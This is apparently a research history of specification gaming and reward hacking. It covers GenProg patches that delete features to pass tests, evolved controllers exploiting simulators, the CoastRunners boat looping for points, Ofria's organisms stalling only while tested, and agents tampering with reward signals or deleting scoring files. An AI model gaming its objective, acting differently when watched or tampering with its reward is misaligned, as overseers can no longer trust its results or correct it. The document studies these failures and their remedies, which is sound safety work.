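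GenProg ran 62,240 times, on 778 programs with four sizes of test set and 20 random seeds for each combination. About a quarter of the runs produced a patch that passed every test GenProg had been given. The median patch passed only 75% of the held-out tests. Larger test sets gave better patches, and the instructor's tests gave better patches than the generated ones. When a program already passed most of its tests, the patch was as likely to break something as to fix it.

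These figures don't measure how often patches gamed the tests, because a patch that fails a quarter of the held-out tests may have deleted a feature or may be a genuine but incomplete fix. The 2015 audits complement each other, since Qi's group read the patches and could tell these cases apart, while Smith's group ran the controlled experiment.

Smith and colleagues also looked at the students' own fixes. The students were in much the same position as GenProg, since they never saw the tests and learned only how many their program had passed. Their fixes failed held-out tests too, and the automated repairs were no worse. The students could read the assignment, yet some still ended up with programs that suited the tests better than the task, so an algorithm's lack of common sense may not fully explain these failures.

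### A wrong answer with a better score

A score is easiest to check when the experimenter already knows the right answer. *Evolutionary Algorithms as fitness function debuggers* (Mansanne, Carrère and colleagues, 1999) describes such a case from oil prospecting. Marc Schoenauer, who also worked on that paper, gives a fuller account with Sebag in *Using Domain Knowledge in Evolutionary System Identification*.

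Prospectors set off an explosion near the surface and record the sound waves that rock layers reflect back. Sound travels at different speeds in different rock, and the task is to infer a map of those speeds from the recordings. The genome here was a list of points, each with a speed, and every spot in the map took the speed of its nearest point. Mutation could add, remove or alter points, and crossover drew a random line across two maps and exchanged the points on one side.

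The researchers had two ways to score a map. The first was to simulate the explosion in it and add up the squared differences between the simulated and real recordings, which was reliable but slow. The second, called semblance, used the map to turn the recordings into a set of images of the subsurface. If the map is right, the reflections from each layer line up horizontally across the images, and semblance measured how well they did. It took about a tenth of the computing time, and the geophysicists considered it more robust, so the team tried it first.

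For these trials, the researchers generated the recordings from an artificial map, so they could score the true answer. Evolution found maps that scored better than the true one but were physically absurd. Schoenauer and Sebag give the example of a layer of very slow rock between two very fast ones, which a beginning geophysics student would reject but nothing in the score ruled out.

This is stronger evidence than most of the anecdotes provide. When a false map scores higher than the true one, the fault must be in the score, and a better search would only be more likely to miss the true one.

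To fix this, the team alternated between the two scores. Evolution ran for five to ten generations on semblance, then two to five on the slow simulation, and then returned to semblance. An absurd map could do well for a few generations, but it was eliminated when the other score took over. On a grid of 80 by 70 cells, the best results had an average error of about 12%, with errors under 5% in three quarters of the area. The remaining quarter must have averaged at least 33%, which is poor, though the geophysicists found the results very encouraging. The run took 200 hours for 20,000 evaluations of each score, or about 36 seconds per pair.

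In their 1999 paper, Mansanne and colleagues make their general claim with a saying they describe as common among practitioners: "If there is a bug in your fitness function, the EA will find it" (EA stands for evolutionary algorithm). One case study can't establish that claim, but the saying is good evidence that people in the field already regarded the problem as general rather than as a series of accidents.

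Schoenauer and Sebag also offer an explanation. Researchers usually take the objective as given and never discuss it, although someone made simplifying choices when writing it down. A measure that experts trust may work only because they never apply it to absurd candidates. Semblance had a good record with maps that a geophysicist might propose, but an evolutionary search generates many that no geophysicist would. This explanation is close to Goodhart's law and would also fit Punch's carbon atoms.

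### Noise and the reality gap

Roboticists could check an evolved controller in a different way, by running it on a real robot. Controllers that worked in simulation often failed on the robot, and roboticists called this difference the reality gap. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, a 1995 study from the University of Sussex, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey asked whether adding noise to the simulator would close the gap.

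The researchers used the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than six centimetres across with eight infrared sensors, and built a simulator from measurements of its sensors and motors. They then evolved neural-network controllers for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and approaching a lamp. They ran each task in three versions of the simulator: one with no noise, one with random errors as large as those measured on the real robot, and one with errors twice that size. They did five runs for each combination, or 30 in all. They then transferred the evolved controllers to the robot and scored, out of ten, how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

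| Noise in the simulator | Match when avoiding obstacles | Match when seeking light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

These samples are small, and the experimenters did the scoring themselves. The individual failures are more persuasive because Jakobi and colleagues could explain how they worked. In the simulator without noise, one controller avoided obstacles by always turning exactly ninety degrees, so it circled the arena indefinitely. A real robot never turns exactly ninety degrees, so its path drifted, and it ran into things because the controller ignored the sensors on one side.

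When the simulator had too much noise, controllers could evolve to rely on it. One light-seeking controller used a sensor on each side, and when the robot faced the lamp directly, both readings were slightly too weak to drive the wheels. In the simulator, random errors regularly pushed both readings over the threshold, so the robot moved forward. The real robot had less noise, so it jittered from side to side and hardly approached the lamp, and the controller's match score was 2.

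Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, proposed a method in which the experimenter decides which features of the simulator a controller may rely on and makes everything else unreliable. The method does not require an accurate simulator.

1. List the interactions between robot and world that are sufficient for the task, and model them. Jakobi calls these the base set. Everything else that the simulator needs in order to run is an implementation aspect, with no counterpart in reality.
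2. Change every implementation aspect at random from one trial to the next, by enough that no controller can do well consistently while depending on it.
3. Change the base set slightly from trial to trial as well, so that controllers have to tolerate the errors that remain in the model.

Conditions in a simulator have to change between trials to keep evolved systems from relying on them. The noise in the 1995 simulator varied from moment to moment, but it was present in every trial, so the light-seeker could rely on it. Ofria's organisms beat a randomised test in a different way, by performing tasks at random.

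A short calculation shows when the second step should work. Suppose that an honest controller scores *H* on every trial. An exploit scores *E* in the fraction *q* of trials where some simulator detail happens to suit it, and nothing in the rest. Its average is *qE*, so selection favours the honest controller when

*q* < *H*/*E*

If an exploit scores 25% more than the intended behaviour, randomisation has to make it fail in more than a fifth of trials to remove its advantage. An exploit that scores ten times as much, like the somersault of Krčah's creatures, would have to fail in more than nine trials out of ten. The method therefore works best when the score has a maximum, which limits how much an exploit can gain.

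Jakobi tested it on a T-shaped maze. A Khepera robot drove up a corridor, passed a lamp on one side, and had to turn towards that side at the junction. A junction is awkward to simulate, so he left it out. The simulated robot drove along one straight corridor, and then the program rotated it and placed it in the middle of another. This put a solid wall behind the robot where the real maze has an opening. The sensor readings for that stretch of wall were high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest, so a successful controller had to ignore those readings. The program also varied the width and length of the corridors, the lit section, the starting angle, the robot's steering and the sensitivity of its sensors.

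The simulator was about 300 lines of code with two small tables of numbers. A run took around four hours, and the same number of trials on a real robot would have taken 17 months. Jakobi transferred one of the evolved networks to a Khepera and ran it 60 times in corridors of three widths, and the robot turned the right way every time. The narrowest corridor was 11 centimetres wide, below the simulator's range of 13 to 23. He also reports success with a second robot that had to use a camera to steer towards a triangle and not a square.

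The method has two drawbacks. If there is too much variation, no controller that can cope will evolve. The experimenter also has to find every implementation aspect, which Jakobi calls the hardest part, because many are accidental by-products of the programming. The strict alternation of food and poison in Ellefsen's experiment was one such by-product, and shuffling the objects amounts to Jakobi's second step.

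*Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) describes a method for evolving controllers that transfer from simulation to a real robot, without the experimenter having to foresee which details of the simulation are unreliable. Most of the evolution happens in simulation, but the algorithm occasionally tests a controller on the real robot and measures how far its behaviour departs from the simulated one. It uses these trials to build a statistical model that predicts, from a controller's behaviour in simulation, how well that behaviour will transfer. Selection then has two objectives, performance in the simulator and predicted transfer. A controller that exploits badly simulated physics performs well in the simulator but scores badly on predicted transfer once the model has enough data. In experiments with a wheeled robot and a four-legged one, the method needed only about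 ten physical trials.

Lehman notes that a simulator relates to reality much as a proxy score relates to the true goal. On this view, the transfer method is a general way to use a few measurements that are hard to obtain to learn where an easier one can be trusted. The seismic team's alternation did something similar more crudely. But both robotics methods, as their designers used them, address faults in the simulator, so they would not have stopped Sims's falling towers, which would also fall in reality.

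### Searching without an objective

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley responded more radically with novelty search, which they introduced in 2008. It drops the objective and selects candidates for behaving differently from what has come before. The experimenter first chooses a way to describe behaviour. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used the place where it finished. The algorithm keeps an archive of past behaviours, and scores each new candidate by its average distance from its *k* nearest neighbours in the archive and the current population:

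novelty(*x*) = (1/*k*) · Σ distance(*x*, neighbour *i*), for *i* = 1 to *k*

Candidates with high novelty reproduce, and some of them enter the archive. A robot that ends up where many others have been gets a low score, even if that place is right next to the goal. As robots reach more places, selection shifts towards places that none has reached.

In one hard maze, several dead ends led close to the goal but were walled off from it. An ordinary evolutionary search, which scored robots by how close they finished to the goal, solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs. Novelty search, which had no information about where the goal was, solved it in 39 of 40.

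This result concerns a slightly different failure from the tower's in the seismic problem, where the right answer did not score highest. In the maze, a robot that reaches the goal does score highest, but a robot in a dead end can also score well, which misleads the search on the way to the goal. Evolutionary researchers call this deception.

Novelty search removes the objective but still relies on the designer's assumptions, because it needs a description of behaviour in which exploring eventually leads to the goal. When Lehman and Stanley opened the maze's outer wall, robots could find endless new places outside, and the method usually failed. A simulator bug that threw robots through walls would also produce new finishing positions, so novelty search might find such bugs faster than an ordinary search.

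Later researchers brought back a measure of quality. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire* (2013) builds on a variant in which a candidate competes on quality only against others that behave similarly. It combines this with the transfer method to evolve, in a single run, a collection of walking gaits that still work on the physical robot. A candidate could again exploit the quality score, but it would displace only those that behave similarly, not the entire population.

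### Unpublished repairs and missing theory

The earlier record contains measurements, controlled experiments and tested remedies, but Lehman, looking back in 2019, thought the field had probably underestimated how common and important the problem was. By his account, experimenters usually patched exploits by trial and error, and sometimes found another in the next run. They seldom published this because it happened before the main experiment and looked like their own mistake.

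The cases in this section are exceptions, but they mostly fit his explanation. Jakobi was studying the reality gap itself, and the auditors of program repair were examining other people's published results. Only the seismic team wrote a paper about the failure of its own score.

Evolutionary computation had no term of its own for this whole problem, and Lehman used "reward hacking", a term from AI safety. Roboticists wrote about the reality gap, repair researchers about overfitting and weak proxies, and novelty-search researchers about deception. Each term covers part of the problem and some things outside it. Without a common name, a researcher with one version of the problem had little chance of finding the others. The 1999 seismic paper cites neither Sims nor Jakobi among its 24 references. The 1995 robotics paper doesn't cite Sims either, although he had published his warning about simulator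 bugs the year before. Comparisons with cases outside the field came later. Lehman cites a colonial bounty on rat tails in Hanoi that led people to farm rats, and *Repairing Automated Repair* (2023), a lecture, opens with a similar story about a bounty on cobras.

Evolutionary computation had some theory for particular cases, but nobody combined it into a general account of when a search will find an exploit before it finds the intended solution. Jakobi came closest, with two conditions that together are enough for a controller to transfer to reality. The controller must rely only on the base set, the real-world features that the simulator models, and it must tolerate errors in how the simulator models them. These conditions explain why a controller fails in reality, but they don't cover a score that measures the wrong thing in a perfect simulator. Qi's group identified another factor, the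 set of solutions the search can reach, when they found that deletions were plentiful in that set and correct patches were rare.

These researchers also did not claim that the problem would get worse as systems became more capable. Qi and colleagues expected progress from richer search spaces and more effective search, but only if combined with information beyond the tests. One example was Prophet, another of Long and Rinard's systems, which learned from past human repairs what a good patch tends to look like and ranked its candidates accordingly. It produced correct patches for 14 of the 105 defects, compared with 2 for GenProg. Tests alone were not enough because a correct patch and a deletion that passes every test get the same score, so a stronger search of the same space would not favor the correct one. None of these studies held a flawed score fixed and strengthened the search step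 by step to see whether exploits became more common.

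## What the safety catalogues contain and where it came from

Safety researchers began listing these failures in the mid-2010s, and at first they took almost nothing from evolutionary computation. Stuart Armstrong's *Examples of AI's behaving badly* (2015), a forum post, begins with a program that avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game, a simulated bicycle that rode in tiny circles, a robot footballer that vibrated against the ball, and Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s in which one useless rule took credit for valuable discoveries. Armstrong, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, later added accidental super-weapons from the computer game *Elite Dangerous*, and programs that supposedly told men from women by their irises but may have relied on mascara.

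A reader brought up Karl Sims in the comments, quoting his 1994 warning about creatures that fall over and vaguely remembering having heard that the first winners had done just that. Another told the story of a neural network that learned to recognise cloudy weather instead of tanks, and several others asked whether it had ever happened.

The bicycle and the footballer both come from reinforcement learning and went wrong through reward shaping, which means rewarding the learner for steps towards a distant goal as well as for reaching it. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who trained the bicycle in 1998, rewarded it for getting closer to the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. If the reward were one point per metre, ignoring any reward for arriving, a bicycle that rode straight to a goal 100 metres away would get 100 points. One that rode around a ring 20 metres across would get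 about 20 metres closer during half of each lap, gain about 20 points, and lose none on the way back. Its total would pass the first bicycle's on the sixth lap.

The repair is to charge for retreat at the same rate. If every position *s* has a value Φ(*s*), and moving from *s* to *s*′ pays

Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

then the payments around any closed loop add up to zero. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that shaping of this form, with an adjustment where later rewards count for less, doesn't change which policy is best. The footballer appears in the same paper. So reinforcement learning had its own cases, and a repair with a proof, well before anyone collected them for the sake of safety.

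### Evolved circuits and a boat race

Evolved circuits reached the safety literature by a different route, through the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a widely read book on the risks of advanced AI. Bostrom used Bird and Layzell's accidental radio to illustrate how a search can make use of things its designers never considered. According to How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots*, which mentions Bostrom's allusion, the experimenters had supplied transistors but no antenna. The printed tracks of the circuit board picked up a very faint signal from nearby machines, and the transistors amplified it.

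Bird and Layzell had published this as a discovery about how new senses can evolve. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* likens unconstrained circuit evolution to tinkering and, in some respects, to natural evolution. Fourteen years later, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) cited the same circuit, together with Thompson's work, as an example of reward hacking in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Their main illustration was a fictional office robot that closes its eyes so it won't see any mess, and the radio was one of their few real cases. They argued that reward hacking is probably a general problem because it occurs in so many domains, and expected it to become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex.

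In December 2016, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark published a case of their own in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, and it became the standard illustration. They described an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route but not directly for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race, so they used the game's score unchanged as the reward. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle widely and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more than human players on average.

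The score was also higher than any boat could earn by completing the course normally, just as the absurd seismic maps outscored the true one, so a better learner would only have circled more efficiently. The case also resembles Sims's tower, because the game computed its score correctly but the score measured the wrong thing.

Sims, Krčah and the GenProg researchers had rewritten their scores by hand. Amodei and Clark's remedies were less familiar. They suggested having the agent imitate human players, adding human feedback, or training on many similar games so that the agent could infer the usual goal of a racing game. All three were meant to draw the goal from a source other than the designer's formula. Amodei and Clark warned that an inferred reward could be wrong too. For example, an agent that had met only small penalties for driving off the road might assume the same in a setting where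 leaving the road is serious.

### The tank legend and its replacements

The best-known story of this kind is probably false. In the usual version, an army trains a neural network to spot tanks in photographs. The network works perfectly on the original photographs but fails on new ones, because the originals showed tanks on cloudy days and empty forest on sunny days. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety research, used the story as a parable but admitted that he had never found its source. Gwern Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, a long web page that grew over many years, began as an attempt to find the source.

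Branwen collected more than twenty versions of the story. They differ on the decade, the army, the number of photographs, who noticed the mistake, and whether the giveaway was cloud, shadow or film development. None includes the project's name. The citations, where there are any, tend to lead back to Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, two critics of AI, who called the story a "legend" in a 1992 article. Hubert Dreyfus retold it in a book that same year without using that word.

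The tank story probably began with a question after a talk. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote to Yudkowsky that, about fifty years earlier, he had stood up after a talk on a tank-detecting network and suggested that it had merely learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs in the early 1960s, which fits Fredkin's date. Kanal recalled that the project went well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. That would have kept them from publishing anything to contradict a rumour. A report from the project describes processing the images in a way that removes absolute brightness, which would have prevented the mistake. The connection between Fredkin's memory and Kanal's project is Branwen's inference, but it explains more than any other account.

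Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, made a real mistake of this kind when he trained a classifier on photographs of 54 classes of insects preserved in alcohol. His students photographed one class at a time, and different bubbles formed in the alcohol on different days. The classifier was surprisingly accurate, but a map of the parts of the image it relied on showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Dietterich concluded that you should randomise even when you don't know what you are controlling for, which is close to Jakobi's advice about simulators.

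Branwen thought it wrong to keep telling a story known to be doubtful, and supplied a long list of alternatives, most with a link and many with a passage from the original paper. The list includes many examples from evolutionary work. In one, Danny Hillis, who designed the Connection Machine computers, adds to the Sims story. He says some early walkers evolved on one of these machines exploited a rounding error in its arithmetic hardware that the programmers hadn't known existed. But Branwen's standards varied. The only source for a story about a Mars mission planner that supposedly recommended killing two thirds of the crew is someone identified by an online username.

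The debunked tank story is also still in the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm caused by AI. The database lists it as Incident 29 and files Branwen's page as a report of the incident.

### A recount of the master list

Krakovna merged the existing lists in April 2018, a few weeks after the collection of evolutionary anecdotes appeared. Her announcement, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, invited readers to submit more examples through a form. She wanted behaviour that was clearly a hack. The list kept by AI Impacts, a research group, is broader and also includes unexpected solutions that succeeded.

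The list had 30 entries at launch and 50 by about the end of 2019. Krakovna and her colleagues reported around 60 in April 2020. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the spreadsheet in a personal code repository, has 62, the newest from 2021. Growth had therefore slowed a good deal, unless Krakovna was removing nearly as many entries as she added.

The table below sorts those 62 entries by type, with rows arranged by the year given for each case. An entry counts as evolutionary if its title, its description or the title of its source mentions evolution, genetic algorithms or artificial life. It counts as reinforcement learning if it describes any other agent or model that learned from a reward.

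| Year of case | Evolution or artificial life | Reinforcement learning | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | 11 | 3 | 2 | 16 |
| 2010–2018 | 13 | 17 | 5 | 35 |
| 2019–2021 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| All | 25 | 30 | 7 | 62 |

The other seven are three tricks by a program that Tom Murphy wrote to play Nintendo games, two by Eurisko, an image-conversion network that hid information in its pictures, and the *Elite Dangerous* weapons. One entry without a year is about a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers on its back. It links to a post from 2018, so it is in the row that covers that year.

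Most of the list's older cases come from evolution, while nearly all of its growth comes from reinforcement learning. Some cases could be placed differently. The tic-tac-toe player that crashed its opponents dates from 1997, but the spreadsheet gives it the date of the 2018 collection. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller in *World Models* with an evolution strategy, but the entry doesn't mention this, so it falls under reinforcement learning. Moving either case would not change the pattern. The shift may have as much to do with who was submitting cases as with where failures were happening, since five entries credit Jan Leike, then a safety researcher at DeepMind.

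Of the 25 evolutionary entries, 14 come from the anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues collected. Among all 62 entries, another ten are credited to Branwen, alone or with others, two to Armstrong, and two to Alex Irpan, a Google engineer who had written about the difficulties of reinforcement learning. These four earlier compilations account for 28 entries, a little under half of the total.

In six of the reinforcement-learning entries, unlike the earlier evolutionary cases, the agent was judged by a person or by a network trained to predict a judgement. GenProg's tests and Sims's speed formula could be badly chosen, but they didn't depend on how a result looked to someone. In one of the six entries, people watched video clips of a simulated robot hand and rated its attempts to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the object and the camera, where it looked as if it were grasping.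 In four others, agents playing Atari games exploited errors in a reward model, such as one that gave credit for shots that barely missed a spider.

A seventh entry, about the game *Road Runner*, is closely related. Agents learn to die at the end of the first level, because repeating part of it earns more points than going on to the second. Saunders and three colleagues trained a network on human judgements to block fatal moves, and it cut deaths from 50 in every 10,000 frames to 1. Some deaths remained because the agent could stumble on ways of dying that looked unlike any in the network's training examples.

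Language models have a single entry, and it is an odd one. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI were training a model to write text that people would rate highly, with a penalty for drifting away from ordinary language. A programming error reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would have reversed the penalty too and produced gibberish, but the same error flipped the penalty back. In the notation used earlier, the model was now maximising

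E[−*r*(*x*, *y*)] − *β* · KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀)

which rewards the most disliked text that still reads like normal English. The run continued overnight while the researchers slept, and the model learned to write obscenities. It had found no loophole at all. It did what the formula asked, and the formula was upside down.

Krakovna's spreadsheet is open to new submissions, so its mix of cases may have changed since that copy was made. Many more cases are now available, including more than three thousand in a 2026 compilation drawn from AI agents in everyday use.

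### Errors in the entries

The *Elite Dangerous* entry doesn't belong on the list. In 2016, players of this space game met computer-controlled ships with impossible weapons, such as a rail gun that fired as fast as a pulse laser, and the press reported that the game's AI had invented them. The developer's community manager blamed a networking fault that had let the ships merge the properties of different weapons. A reader of Armstrong's post later found an explanation by one of the game's programmers, and also pointed out that players had described the weapons as random and fairly rare, which is not how a learned strategy would look. Krakovna's entry quotes the networking explanation, but its first sentence still describes the AI as "crafting" the weapons.

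Eurisko is better documented than its entries suggest. Douglas Lenat built it to discover heuristics, or rules of thumb, each with a number for its worth. He noticed that one heuristic did nothing useful, yet its number kept rising. It looked for the most valuable new concepts and recorded itself as their creator. The spreadsheet describes this as a game-playing agent that accrues points, and cites only a 1984 magazine-style article by the journalist George Johnson. Branwen gives a page reference to Lenat's 1983 paper, which is a first-hand source, though it is only Lenat's account of his own program.

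The second Eurisko entry concerns a naval war game that the program won two years running with fleets of stationary, defenceless ships. The entry names Lenat as author but links to Johnson's article. Whether winning this way counts as gaming the objective is as debatable as it is for the tic-tac-toe player.

Other descriptions changed in the retelling. The spreadsheet calls the tic-tac-toe player's distant moves "invalid", but the trick worked because the board had no edge. Its entry on Ellefsen's food-and-poison networks refers to "input images" of mushrooms, although the networks were simple learners, not image classifiers. Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed The System* (2018) went further and reported that the resulting model was unreliable in the real world, although nobody had ever used it there. Krakovna and colleagues present the targets in the boat race as a shaping reward given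 to the agent, but Amodei and Clark had used the game's own score. This difference affects the remedy, because Ng's theorem shows how to shape a reward safely but doesn't help a designer who chose the wrong objective.

Some entries are poorly sourced. For the soft robots that vibrated against the floor, the "Original source" column gives the 2013 paper by Cheney and colleagues, which never mentions the exploit. The entry for the robot footballer cites Ng's paper, but the robot belonged to David Andre and Astro Teller, who had told Russell about it privately. The entry for an image classifier that evolved to guess labels from the files' locations on a hard drive is based on a comment in an online discussion of Microsoft's management.

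Some entries are accurate but may not be gaming. Lehman's group, for example, counts Thompson's circuit as a legitimate solution. Branwen raises a similar doubt about the radio. It produced the oscillating signal that Bird and Layzell had selected for, so one could treat the laboratory as a biased dataset. This is harder to accept, because the circuit was relaying an oscillation and not generating one, but it isn't unreasonable. Krakovna and colleagues place gaming and ingenuity on a spectrum, with Move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo at the good end, and concede that they have no objective way to divide it.

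Krakovna removed at least one doubtful case. In November 2018 the list included a skin-cancer classifier that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, since dermatologists tend to measure the lesions that worry them. It is missing from the later copy. She may have decided that the flaw was in the data, not the objective, although she kept the alternating mushrooms case, which has much the same flaw.

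Without the entries questioned here, more than fifty would remain. Most of those have a paper or a video by the people who ran the experiment, so they are enough to support the claim that this failure occurs across many methods and tasks. The errors matter more when someone relies on a single case.

### Ofria's organisms as a treacherous turn

One case came to be treated as much more important without any new evidence. In the 2018 collection, Charles Ofria's digital organisms "play dead" in front of a test that acts like a predator. Armstrong highlighted the story for safety readers that year, but it attracted more attention after Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, found it in a Chinese social media post and traced it to the collection. He passed it on to Luke Muehlhauser, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. *Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021) presented it as a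 real example of something Bostrom had predicted.

A treacherous turn, in Bostrom's sense, happens when an AI behaves well while it is weak and being tested, because that is how it gets released, and then pursues its real aims once people can no longer stop it. Some of Muehlhauser's acquaintances thought this was unrealistic even for a machine far more intelligent than any that existed, but he answered that it had already happened twenty years earlier.

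His own definition is narrower. It requires a system to learn to detect when it is being tested, change its behaviour to hide the unwanted property, and show that property after the test. Ofria's first batch of organisms, which stalled when given the test's unchanging inputs, fits this well, apart from the word "learn". The second batch doesn't fit, because Ofria had randomised the inputs, so the organisms had nothing to detect and passed by chance.

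Neither batch supports the part of Bostrom's argument that sceptics find hardest to believe, that an AI will understand its situation and bide its time. The organisms understood nothing, and selection kept those that happened to stall during the test. The case shows that systems can come to behave differently under test without intelligence or intent, as long as the test decides what survives and differs from normal conditions in some way they can exploit. This claim is weaker than Muehlhauser's headline but in one way more worrying, because it applies to much simpler systems.

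A comment under the post cites a controlled example from DeepMind, whose researchers built a small environment where an agent had to behave well in simulation before it could act in reality. Black-box optimisers, which like evolution judge a candidate only by its overall result, showed behaviour resembling a treacherous turn.

Krakovna's list includes the organisms under the title "Playing dumb" and credits both Lehman's collection and Muehlhauser, so the entry was probably added in 2021 or later, at least three years after most of the other stories from that collection. The evolutionary researchers had published the case most relevant to safety testing, but safety researchers were slow to use it.

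### What the lists added

Reviewing the list around the end of 2019, Krakovna estimated that she had spent about ten hours creating and maintaining it. She credited the hard work to the people who had compiled the earlier lists, naming Branwen, Lehman, Irpan and Catherine Olsson, and to those who had submitted cases. She had shortened the summaries, put them into a common format and decided which cases fitted the definition. She thought the list had spread because it was fun to read, easy to refer to and regularly updated.

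The list reached general readers in November 2018, when Hackaday shared it, as did the blog kottke.org in a post called *How AI Agents Cheat*. One user of the list said they used to make up examples on the spot when talking about AI risk, without knowing whether anything like them had happened. The list gave them real examples with sources, and the sources were the more valuable part, given the errors described above.

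The common format also put evolved creatures, game-playing agents and robots side by side. Evolutionary researchers in the 1990s had no such collection, which is partly why the seismic team didn't cite Sims. Peter Vamplew, who had contributed the example of a line-following robot that reversed along a straight piece of track to avoid a bend, helped make the descriptions more uniform. One reader objected to the label in a comment preserved with the copy of Krakovna's post in Longterm Wiki's *specification gaming examples database*, arguing that "gaming" and "hack" suggest a system that knows what the user wants and decides to ignore it. Nothing in the evolved cases supports that idea, but an entry in which a robot hand "pretends" to grasp an object invites it.

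Krakovna's review adds an argument that the evolutionary literature had not made. She observed that people who are shown one example tend to reply that the designer could simply close the loophole, but after fifty examples they find it easier to see that closing loopholes one at a time will not scale, because each looks obvious only in hindsight.

This is persuasive as an argument about foresight. A designer who has an independent 95% chance of spotting each of fifty loopholes has only about an 8% chance of spotting them all. But that calculation assumes one task with fifty loopholes, and the list mostly covers different tasks with one loophole each. It shows that many competent people missed something, but not that they kept missing things after the first repair.

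Systems often learned the intended behaviour once their designers removed the loophole. Sims's creatures walked once he let them settle, and Ellefsen's networks learned once he shuffled the food. A team at DeepMind found that its agent had fooled a wall-mounted sensor instead of stacking two blocks against it, and after they fixed the bug, the agent learned to stack. A commenter on Armstrong's post argued that a designer needn't close every loophole, only make cheating harder than doing the work. Jakobi's randomised simulators succeed under roughly that condition.

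Cases where a repair led to another exploit, such as Krčah's jumpers and Punch's carbon atoms, are better evidence for Krakovna's conclusion. Irpan gives a secondhand example from reinforcement learning. A researcher rewarded a simulated robot for driving a nail into a hole, and it punched the nail in with its limbs. When the researcher added a reward for picking up the hammer, the robot picked it up and threw it at the nail. The spreadsheet has columns for videos, authors and links, but none for what the experimenters tried next or whether it worked, so its 62 entries don't show how common such sequences are.

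## What safety researchers added beyond the examples

A list of cases shows that a failure happens, but not when to expect it or how to prevent it. Safety researchers had begun working on both questions two years before Krakovna published her list, and evolutionary researchers already had part of the answer.

### Causes and remedies

Amodei and colleagues looked for general causes behind these cases and listed six. They thought this more useful than treating each case as one designer's mistake and simply advising designers to choose better objectives.

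| Cause | Their example | Closest evolutionary case |
|---|---|---|
| The system observes its goal imperfectly | A robot, paid for seeing no mess, closes its eyes | GenProg's sorting tests checked only the order of the output |
| Complicated systems contain more bugs | A player can run arbitrary code from inside *Super Mario* | Sims's jumpers exploited a collision bug |
| A learned reward has to judge abstract concepts | Misleading inputs fool the network that judges | None |
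| A proxy stops tracking the goal under pressure (Goodhart's law) | A robot, paid by its use of cleaning supplies, pours bleach down the drain | The seismic maps that beat the true one |
| The objective feeds on itself | An advertising system prints popular ads in larger type, which makes them more popular | None |
| Something the agent can reach computes the reward | A game-playing agent alters the sensor that counts its score | A program deleted the answer files that GenProg's scoring code used |

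Two of the causes have no counterpart in the evolutionary experiments because those experiments used fixed scoring formulas, which were not learned from examples and did not change with use. The closest parallel to the advertising system is Eurisko, in which a useless rule kept raising its own worth.

Several of the ten remedies that Amodei's group proposed also resembled earlier work on evolved systems. One was careful engineering, which Sims and Feldt had practised on their simulators. Another, combining several rewards, resembles the seismic team's alternation between two scores. Capping the reward limits what an agent can gain from an exploit, which matters for the same reason as in Jakobi's randomised simulators. "Adversarial blinding" would hide from an agent how its reward is produced. Ofria had tried something similar when he disguised his test, with only partial success.

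Other proposals had no obvious precedent. A second learning system could serve as the reward function and search for situations that the first system rates highly but a human would rate poorly. An agent that plans ahead could lose reward for merely planning to overwrite its reward function. Designers could train the reward function in advance, where the agent could not affect it, or make it more resistant to misleading inputs. They could try to make the agent indifferent to certain variables, such as the content of its own reward function. They could also plant a weakness as a trip wire and stop any agent that exploited it.

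The group tested none of this, but called for experiments because earlier work on the problem had been mostly theoretical. Their prediction that reward hacking would become more common was also untested. They argued that a more complex agent has more strategies open to it and so is more likely to find a workable exploit, just as larger programs contain more bugs.

### Gaming the score and tampering with it

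In her review of the list, Krakovna separated two failures that the list mixed together. In reward gaming, the designer has written the wrong reward, as in the boat race. Reward tampering comes from a flaw in how a program implements the reward, or from the reward being part of an environment the agent can affect. Her example of tampering is an agent that found a bug in the arcade game Q*bert that made the platforms blink and gave it millions of points.

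This is close to the older division between a flawed score, as with the tower, and a faulty simulator, as with the aircraft brake. But Krakovna added that an agent that gained control of its own reward signal would be a different kind of problem. She knew of no real example, probably because the agents of the time had so few actions available.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) reserves the word "tampering" for an agent's improper influence on the process that produces its reward. An agent may change the reward function itself, for instance by editing its code or corrupting the feedback that trains it. Or it may distort the information the function receives about the world, as the robot hand did by hovering between the camera and the object.

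By this definition, the program that deleted GenProg's answer files was arguably tampering, since those files were part of the scoring procedure. Deleting them gave it no advantage over competing programs, but a reinforcement learner, which has no competitors, would have received a perfect score and learned to delete the files again.

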